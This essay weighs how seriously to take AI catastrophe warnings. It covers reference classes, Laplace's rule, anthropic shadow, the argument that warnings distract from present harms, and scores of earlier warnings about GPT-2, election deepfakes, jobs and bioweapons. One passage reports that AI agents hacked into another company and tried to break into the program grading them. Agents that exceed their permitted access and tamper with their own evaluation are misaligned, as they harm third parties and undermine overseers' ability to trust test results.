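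It is harder to say whether all the Y2K repair work was necessary. Some sceptics point out that countries which did little also had few problems. This is the right kind of comparison, but it is imperfect because those countries often ran software that Western companies had already repaired, or had fewer computers to go wrong. Engineers could test a system more directly by setting its clock to the last second of 1999 and watching what happened. These tests showed which systems needed repair, though not that all the money was well spent. By the end of 1999, governments also knew the repairs would mostly work, so they were fairly confident that there would be no disaster. Nobody has a comparable repair for a misaligned superintelligence, or a comparable way to test for the problem in advance.

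### How the reference class changes the answer

The four cases show how easily a comparison can mix predictions of different sizes from people with different knowledge, which makes a large difference to the numbers. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) assembled several reference classes for superhuman AI and calculated the chance of human extinction over fifty years that each suggested. The weighted averages for four of these classes are as follows.

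| Reference class | Suggested chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Species that died out after a much more intelligent species arose | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Accidents involving existing AI systems | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. Using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one lowers the figure for species from 6.7% to 0.5%. He calls the exercise rough and stresses that it required many subjective judgements.

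Critics of the method call it "reference-class tennis", in which each side serves its favourite class at the other until they are back to arguing from intuition. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Anyone who worries a great deal about AI is probably thinking of what humans did to other large animals. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, hold that no suitable class exists.)

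One way to choose a reference class is to ask what its members have in common. Past predictions of doom resemble the AI warnings in how people came to believe them, so they are useful evidence about the believers. The extinct animals faced something much cleverer than they were, as humanity would in a world with superintelligence. If that analogy holds, their extinction is evidence about the danger itself.

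### Laplace's rule and fifty failures

Suppose a sceptic wins the argument over reference classes, and everyone agrees that the AI warning belongs with fifty earlier predictions of catastrophe that all failed. It is tempting to conclude that the chance of this one coming true is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, which Sevilla and Erdil, in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, describe as a common tool among forecasters, gives a different answer. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

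1/(n + 2).

With fifty failures, that is 1/52, or about 1.9%.

To derive the rule, let p be the unknown chance that any given prediction of this type comes true, and assume at the start that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after seeing them a reasonable person weights each value of p by that amount. The average value of p is then

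∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

A 1.9% chance of extinction would justify a precaution that is worth taking at 1%, so the sceptic can't dismiss the warning even if every past prediction of disaster failed. But the 1.9% figure depends on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful here.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Before any trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of success, which few people would give the first prophecy of the end of the world. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events for this reason, and recommends a lower starting probability. For threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff used a different starting assumption that gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. After fifty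 failures it yields 1/102, or about 1%. Starting with a much lower probability could give a result far below that.

The rule also treats the predictions as independent trials with the same chance of coming true. Nuclear winter and the cobalt bomb both required a nuclear war, so they were hardly independent. Ehrlich also helped organise the campaigns about both nuclear winter and overpopulation. There is also little reason to think that a famine in the 1970s and an AI takeover ever had the same probability.

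Finally, the estimate depends on what counts as a trial. If only the three clear failures in Landau-Taylor's list count, the rule gives 1/5, or 20%. It would be absurd to become ten times more worried about AI because some of the old predictions turned out to be untested. The estimate jumps only because the assumed 50% dominates when there are few trials. Counting every invention as a trial lowers the estimate instead. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies the rule to Bostrom's image of humanity drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that causes extinction. After a thousand harmless draws, the chance that the next ball is black is only 0.1%, but most inventions, like the zip, were never feared in the first place.

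A similar problem arises when the trials are periods of time. If fifty years have passed without a disaster, treating them as fifty trials gives about a 50% chance of at least one in the next fifty years, while treating them as one long trial gives 33%. Sevilla and Erdil propose a modified rule for such cases.

Even without assuming a rate in advance, the record of failed predictions is evidence against high rates. If each of fifty independent predictions had a 10% chance of coming true, all fifty would fail only 0.5% of the time. They would all fail 61% of the time if each had a 1% chance, and 95% of the time if each had a 0.1% chance. The record therefore makes a 10% rate very unlikely but barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, and many decisions about precautions depend on that difference.

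### Why nobody can look back on a fulfilled extinction prediction

A deeper problem with the record may be that if any prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Any historian who checks will therefore find that every such prediction failed, however dangerous the past was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this idea mainly for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. Given that humans exist now, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

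PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the formula gives about 9%, so the catastrophe would occur 5.5 times as often as survivors would find evidence of it. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. The paper concludes that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

The argument also applies to part of the case for the collider's safety, which was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with more energy than any accelerator, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that observers would always find their own planet intact. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoid this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* by using the date the Earth formed. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, observers would probably find themselves on one that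 formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so they conclude that such disasters are very rare. On their figures, disasters that would destroy space itself happen less than once in a billion years within a volume the size of the Milky Way.

For AI, the argument would mean that the long run of failed extinction predictions should not reassure us. The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He agrees that nobody could observe their own extinction, but denies that this makes survival uninformative. He imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety and could have seen humanity die out. She sees that it didn't, and reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. A human has the same facts about the Earth's history, and it would be odd if he had to ignore them merely because he would not exist had things gone differently.

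Thomas also explains where the factor of 5.5 misleads. It measures how far below the true rate someone should expect the observed frequency to fall if they already know that rate and know that humanity has survived. But people studying history know the frequency and want to estimate the rate. For them, survival is evidence that the rate was low, because a high rate would probably have killed everyone. In his model, this evidence exactly cancels the bias, so the plain historical frequency is a sound guide. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an independent criticism, also finds the plain frequency probably acceptable, although its author admits a high chance of having missed something.

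Thomas's argument seems stronger. If so, sceptics can fairly count humanity's survival as evidence, but the record is short. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, and nobody has built a superintelligence.

The difficulty applies only to disasters that leave few or no observers. If a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 99% chance of surviving it, the factor of 5.5 would shrink to about 1.005. Plagues, famines and wars that kill millions leave plenty of people to record them. By one count, eleven events since 1500 have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about one every fifty years. Events that kill 10% are about ten times rarer. A sceptic who wants to show that warnings of disaster usually fail could therefore start by scoring every past warning of mass death that can be found, including Baldwin's, which would count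 as wrong about the end of civilisation but right about the bombers.

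## The case for putting documented harms first

Some people think governments can set priorities for AI without deciding whether past predictions of doom are a good guide to its risks. A council can count the accidents at a road junction, install traffic lights and count again, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened. On this view, governments should deal first with the harms AI already causes, and should not let fears of extinction take time and money away from reducing those harms.

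The science writer Philip Ball lists many such harms in Prospect, including the theft of intellectual property, the flood of poor-quality generated material online, the energy use of data centres and job displacement. He also worries about how much power society's infatuation with AI gives to the companies selling it. None of these harms requires an AI that could replace or kill everyone.

A committee of Britain's House of Lords took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The paper itself is harsher, accusing wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" and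 pointing to the misinformation that spread in Kenya before chatbots existed.

Documented harms have a practical advantage, because a government knows they are real and can check whether its remedy worked. But being easy to observe doesn't make a harm large, and a harm that has never happened can still be worth guarding against, which is why a council should inspect a dam above a town even if it has never burst. People who want documented harms to come first therefore need a reason to give estimates of catastrophe little weight, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed one.

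### Probability and legitimacy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction to a sceptic. They argue that base rates can't justify one, because extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. They think we can't use animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or fatal accidents to estimate how likely it is that anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

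A forecaster could instead rely on a theory. No astronomer has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large impacts should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, because the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

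That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that produced the 0.38% estimate, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants were offered money to persuade one another and spent months trying, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor found little in the forecasters' written reasons beyond speculation that anyone could offer. They also suspect that the numbers are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They do not think that a good record on ordinary questions would show who is right about extinction.

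Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, it owes an explanation to the companies and users who would have benefited from them. It can't give one if all it has is a probability estimate that the forecasters themselves can't explain. On this argument, even a correct estimate would not justify the ban if nobody could show why it was correct.

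This is a good objection to basing policy on forecasts, but the principle seems too demanding as a general rule. Taxpayers who think war is unlikely still have to pay for the army, even though no theory gives a reliable probability of war. This is acceptable partly because a legislature debated the matter and voters can replace its members. An open vote could make some AI restrictions legitimate too, even while people still disagree about the risk.

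### Whether policymakers can do without the numbers

People who defend forecasting reply that officials who refuse to use probabilities still have to act on some view of what is likely. Words such as "unlikely" hide disagreement, because people interpret them differently. Numbers also make changes in opinion easier to see. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had been estimating the chance that it would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while news outlets were still publishing confident articles on both sides.

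The Ukraine example shows that probabilities can be useful when a question has no obvious reference class, but it does little to show that anyone can reliably estimate the probability of extinction. The forecasters could watch troop movements, and they learned the answer within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this type, and think that governments could use predictions about AI's economic effects or its performance on well-designed tests.

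In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price offers a better reply. People managing risks often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, he points out, since doing nothing is also a choice. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and there were no large trials to settle this thousandfold disagreement. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubbery seals in the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them.

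Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the Thiokol engineers had a specific explanation about a part they had designed. Price agrees that the engineers' expertise was exceptionally clear, and that the link between AI researchers and a machine nobody has built is less direct. So the Thiokol case supports listening to experts who can explain how a disaster would happen, even if they can't say exactly how likely it is, but it gives less support for listening to experts who offer only a percentage.

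As Alexander objected in his reply to Cowen, an unreliable estimate does not show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the 2024 essay that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader fairly asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Another pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a particular measure would change the risk. For asteroids, they can start from what would happen if nobody intervened, but people on both sides of the AI debate have no such starting point, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

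The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. Price puts it on anyone who wants to set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would do so much harm. These positions are more compatible than they look, because Price is discussing when to take a risk seriously and Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing when to restrict people. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called threats to humanity's existence one of several "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were studying them.

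### Policies for people who disagree about the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor still stand by the 2024 argument. *At a glance*, their list of their own essays, includes work from July 2026 and still describes the argument as foundational. They developed it in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they call an AI takeover a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help to find out. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The comparison gives little reason to ignore speculative risks, since the astronomers got their answer by continuing to look.

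They propose that governments choose policies which people with very different values can accept, and which stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory accident reporting, more technical expertise in government and more research into risks. They reject "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on open models. They think it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power, which would worsen the dangers they consider most important, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press.

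One part of the programme fails their own test. They want governments to cautiously encourage competition and open models, while admitting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. If they are wrong about superintelligence, the policy could do harm. They advise governments to be ready to change course, but a government can't undo the release of an open model the way it can repeal a reporting rule, because people will already have downloaded copies.

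The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) calls an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that have not happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of government. It argues that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the case for it must be. The paper does not oppose all precaution. It describes American export controls on chips as modest and says that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But it estimates that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a limit would gain only months. It recommends using that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids from cyberattacks and to screen orders for synthetic biology, though it concedes that governments have so far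 done little of this.

That essay is mostly about people misusing AI. On AI that misbehaves by itself, *AI as Normal Technology* argued that an unreliable system would fail tests in less important settings long before anyone gave it real power. When OpenAI's agents hacked into another company in the summer of 2026, they also tried to break into the program grading them, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* recounts. The incident partly fits the prediction, since the behaviour came to light during a test, but the test was dangerous because nobody stopped the agents in time. The incident also makes AI agents acting against their developers' wishes a documented harm, though one very far from extinction.

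### The charge that catastrophe is good advertising

Many people who want to put present harms first also think that warnings of catastrophe benefit the companies that issue them. An AI that might destroy the world must be very powerful, and a powerful product attracts customers and investors. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Ball doubts that enthusiasts and doomers differ as much as people suppose, since both describe the technology as immensely powerful. Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people the warnings "might be a marketing strategy, at least in part". She urges the public to be wary of companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk".

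Other suspicions arose in September 2026, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) says that AI leaders may want relief from an expensive race, a cartel with compliant regulators, or a way to avoid outside regulation. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler offered a possible answer some fifty years ago when he argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

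These motives are plausible, but together they can explain almost anything a company does, so they can't show which statements are sincere. A company that asks for regulation can be accused of trying to capture the regulator, one that proposes voluntary limits of trying to prevent regulation, and one that says nothing of hiding the danger. There is also evidence against the simplest version of the charge. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. It also cites a 2024 complaint by whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. This doesn't look like a company eager to advertise danger, although it might welcome vague talk about superintelligence and still suppress specific complaints.

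Even proof of a selfish motive would not show that a warning was false. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The motive does affect how much the warning should change someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and thinks an AI executive would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The executive's warning should still raise the estimate, but only to about 1.3%. A warning from a person with nothing to gain, who would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not, should raise the estimate from 1% to about 7.5%.

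Price makes the same distinction, saying that well-designed institutions filter out attacks on the motives of people who give warnings unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. The Irish Times column accepts that suspicion of AI leaders is natural but points out that governments rightly regulate banks, drug manufacturers and nuclear plants. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) also suspect self-interest but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

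Whether AI developers are honest is a separate question from whether they are competent to predict AI's effects on society. The marketing charge hardly applies to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Ball objects that journalists assume the people who make AI must know best what it will do to the world. The linguist Emily Bender similarly told him that the news treats industry figures credulously and puts critics in a "sceptics box". This is a good reason to consult economists, political scientists and others about whether a catastrophe is likely, but not to exclude the engineers.

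### Three experiments on distraction

Critics also charge that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, whatever the speaker's motive. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

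Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

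If catastrophe distracts people, the headlines about existential threats should lower their ratings of immediate harms. The effects on those ratings were as follows.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
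| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few of that many tests would probably look significant by luck. The headlines did make people more worried about existential threats, raising the capability rating by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale. But participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

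The only sign of distraction is May's fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which is small and narrowly misses the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Judging by the unadjusted p-value, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. So if a few headlines do distract people in this way, the effect is probably slight.

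Some readers have concluded too much from this. According to the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The participants read five headlines once, which can't show what years of coverage would do. They could also give every danger a high rating, whereas a minister has to divide staff among dangers and a parliament has to divide its time among bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

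Campaigners may still have a tactical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings centred on extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups, so they have an interest in what persuades the public, but their advice could help even a campaigner who cares mainly about extinction.

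### Laws, grants and legislative time

Swoboda and colleagues examine an institutional version of the charge, in which talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for future systems, and these effects distract from present harms. They find most of this unsupported. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives already had power before they were asked about extinction.

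Their evidence on legislation is mixed in quality. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These cases show that leaders did not forget about present harms, but not what California's legislators would have done with the time they spent on the vetoed bill.

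Swoboda and colleagues also rely on evidence that Grunewald collected in 2023, so their paper does not independently confirm it. That evidence indicates that online searches about AI ethics held steady or grew as extinction became a prominent topic, and that organisations working on present harms continued to receive funding. The Ford Foundation, for instance, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The larger second grant is hard to reconcile with a collapse in support. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so this one may have been in progress before extinction made headlines that spring.

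Growth in funding also doesn't rule out distraction. Suppose a foundation's spending on AI rises from $10 million to $20 million, and the part for present harms rises from $8 million to $12 million. Organisations working on present harms have more money, but their share has fallen from 80% to 60%. Whether they lost anything depends on whether the foundation would have spent the extra $10 million on AI if nobody had mentioned extinction. If it wouldn't have, the talk of catastrophe may have brought them $4 million.

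Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs between reducing current harms and preventing extinction are real. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, may reduce discrimination but do little to prevent extinction, so money spent on it would not serve both goals. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is another possible case, since three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. To find out whether those harms lost attention as a result, researchers would have to track the staff, money and parliamentary time devoted to them before and after the summit, and compare Britain with similar countries where extinction was less prominent in politics. One author of the paper works for the Future of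 Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, so it would be better for researchers with no stake in the result to do this study.

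## Which near-term AI warnings were exaggerated

Nearly everyone in the dispute, including many who fear a catastrophe, accepts that people have exaggerated the near-term harms of AI. Checking this requires knowing who made each claim, what probability and date they gave, and what happened afterwards. It also requires reading the original statement, because headlines tend to drop the caveats. Six of the best-known warnings have had quite different outcomes.

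### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of fairly coherent prose, but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications", saying that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI gave no probability or date for any of these misuses. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

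OpenAI then published the model in stages. The version it released in February was 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. Larger versions followed in May and August. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that misuse of the version already available or a discovery by one of its research partners could change the plan.

OpenAI's partners tested how realistic the worries about GPT-2 were. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for a version half its size and 6.07 for one a quarter of its size. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for white supremacy or jihadism. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though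 it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI said that people might misuse the model but did not predict that they would, so its warning was not a failed forecast. Critics often treat it as an early false alarm, though. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Kapoor and Narayanan at the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists it among fears about AI misinformation that did not come true.

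The delay may still have been a poor precaution. Larger models were available by November, and OpenAI had known from the start that other researchers could replicate GPT-2. The nine-month delay therefore probably prevented little harm, though it also had little downside. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni doubted at the time that the model deserved so much fanfare, but four years later he gave a much more alarming warning himself.

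### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In a December Associated Press story published by Fortune (2023), Etzioni said of the 2024 US presidential election, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation." He said he could not prove his forecast and hoped to be wrong, but was "completely terrified". He worried that, a few days before the vote, deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos, images or recordings) might show, for example, President Biden being rushed to hospital or a bombing that never happened.

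Two weeks later, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the biggest risk of the next two years, based on a survey of more than 1,400 experts, policymakers and business leaders. In an article about the results, the World Economic Forum (2024) predicted "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process".

Neither warning included a number. Etzioni's "I expect" suggests that he thought a tsunami of misinformation was more likely than not. The Forum ranked risks by severity, not likelihood, and its misinformation category included lies that people tell without AI.

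Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that WIRED magazine recorded in elections worldwide in 2024, and found no intent to deceive in half of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. The researchers estimated that people could have made each of the 39 deceptive items without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring an actor or a video editor. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found that cruder fakes made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-generated ones.

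This evidence has some weaknesses. The WIRED list surely missed cases, and Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they were judging their own forecast. Their comparison of costs may also understate what AI changed. In the best-known American case, a robocall used a clone of Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Making the recording took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. Saving a few hundred dollars hardly matters for a single recording, but it could matter a great deal to someone making thousands.

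Even so, AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they did seem effective at stirring up partisan hostility. This is a real harm, but much smaller than the one Etzioni described.

People already had good reason in 2023 to doubt that fakes would change many votes. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had reported in 2017 that, across 40 field experiments, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. False advertisements have to persuade the same voters, though they may be more shocking than honest ones. The warnings were exaggerated as forecasts for 2024 because they went beyond the evidence available at the time.

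### The same warning two years later

Campaigns used AI far more in political advertising in the 2026 American midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on advertisements made or enhanced with AI in the whole 2024 campaign. By May 2026 it had found 33 such advertisements. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 by early September, with spending of just under $80 million. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports 220 advertisements and $137 million by 11 October.

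The increase is so large that better detection is unlikely to explain all of it. But the figures do not measure deception. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Salon, 2026) reports that some sponsors used AI only to improve the pictures, while others made deepfakes, including one of the former government scientist Anthony Fauci running around a state fair with an enormous syringe.

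An advertisement from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee showed a computer-generated James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading aloud posts that the real Talarico wrote years ago. The imitation then comments, "So true". The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that the words "AI generated" were in small type that viewers could easily miss. Only 27% of the 220 advertisements had any AI label.

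Lower costs seem to be part of the reason for the change. One maker of campaign advertisements said a scene that once cost $2 million to film can now cost about $200,000. Kapoor and Narayanan were probably right that AI saved little on the crude fakes of 2024, but this saving is much larger.

Nobody has yet shown that these advertisements changed an election result. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study which found that people struggle to recognise deepfake videos and that the videos affect their opinions. Researchers at New York University suggest that such advertisements are probably better at mobilising supporters and raising money than at changing votes, according to a second-hand account in UA.News, *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). The advertisements come mostly from parties and known political groups, whereas Etzioni feared anonymous hoaxes. He was right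 that campaigns would use the technology widely, but he expected this too soon, and the effect on voters is still unknown.

### Entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise American unemployment to 10–20%. He gave no probability, and "could" is too vague to score, but he did specify how large the effects might be and when they might occur, between May 2026 and May 2030.

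In *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, Lichtenberg (2025) cites an early sign that Amodei might be right. The employment consultants Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that layoffs rose by 140% in July 2025 and connected nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates". This is weak evidence because it covers only one month and "technological updates" could include changes unrelated to AI.

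*No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's update of their study of American employment, offers better evidence. It found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is in the direction Amodei forecast, and it appears in the group where the effect he predicted should show up first.

But a 19% gap could arise without any jobs disappearing. If employment in the exposed jobs stayed at 100 while employment in the comparison group rose from 100 to 123, the gap would be about 19%. Some of the gap may also have causes other than AI. Even if AI caused all of it through job losses, the loss would be well short of half.

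Amodei's forecast is unresolved. The earliest date in his range has passed without the predicted collapse, but by October 2026 only five months of the four-year window had gone by. A prediction that half of these jobs would disappear by 2026 would have been wrong, as would an assurance that young workers had nothing to worry about.

### Help for novices in biology

Amodei also gave one of the most specific warnings about biological weapons. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee there was a "substantial risk" that, within two to three years, AI would let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks by supplying the knowledge they lacked. The absence of an attack does not refute him, because he was predicting a capability, and people may be able to carry out such an attack without anyone choosing to.

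*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a trial that tested the capability more directly. The investigators randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that relied on the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The investigators did not know who was in which group.

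The main question was how many people would complete the core sequence of tasks. The results were as follows.

| Measure | AI group | Internet group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |

The AI models did not help people finish, since four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. But these numbers are too small to rule out a substantial benefit. A rough calculation suggests that if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the difference about seven times in ten.

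The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped considerably or even hindered slightly.

The trial counts against the early end of Amodei's range, because two years after his testimony the models were not turning novices into competent virologists. It can't settle the later end, July 2026, because companies have released much stronger models since the trial. It also can't show how much AI would help someone with proper training. The warning is unresolved, and "substantial risk" is so vague that Amodei could defend it after almost any result.

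### Water for data centres

Most claims about AI's water use concern a harm it is supposedly already causing, so people can check them now. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) estimated that GPT-3 used 10 to 50 ml of water per medium-length response. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.26 ml.

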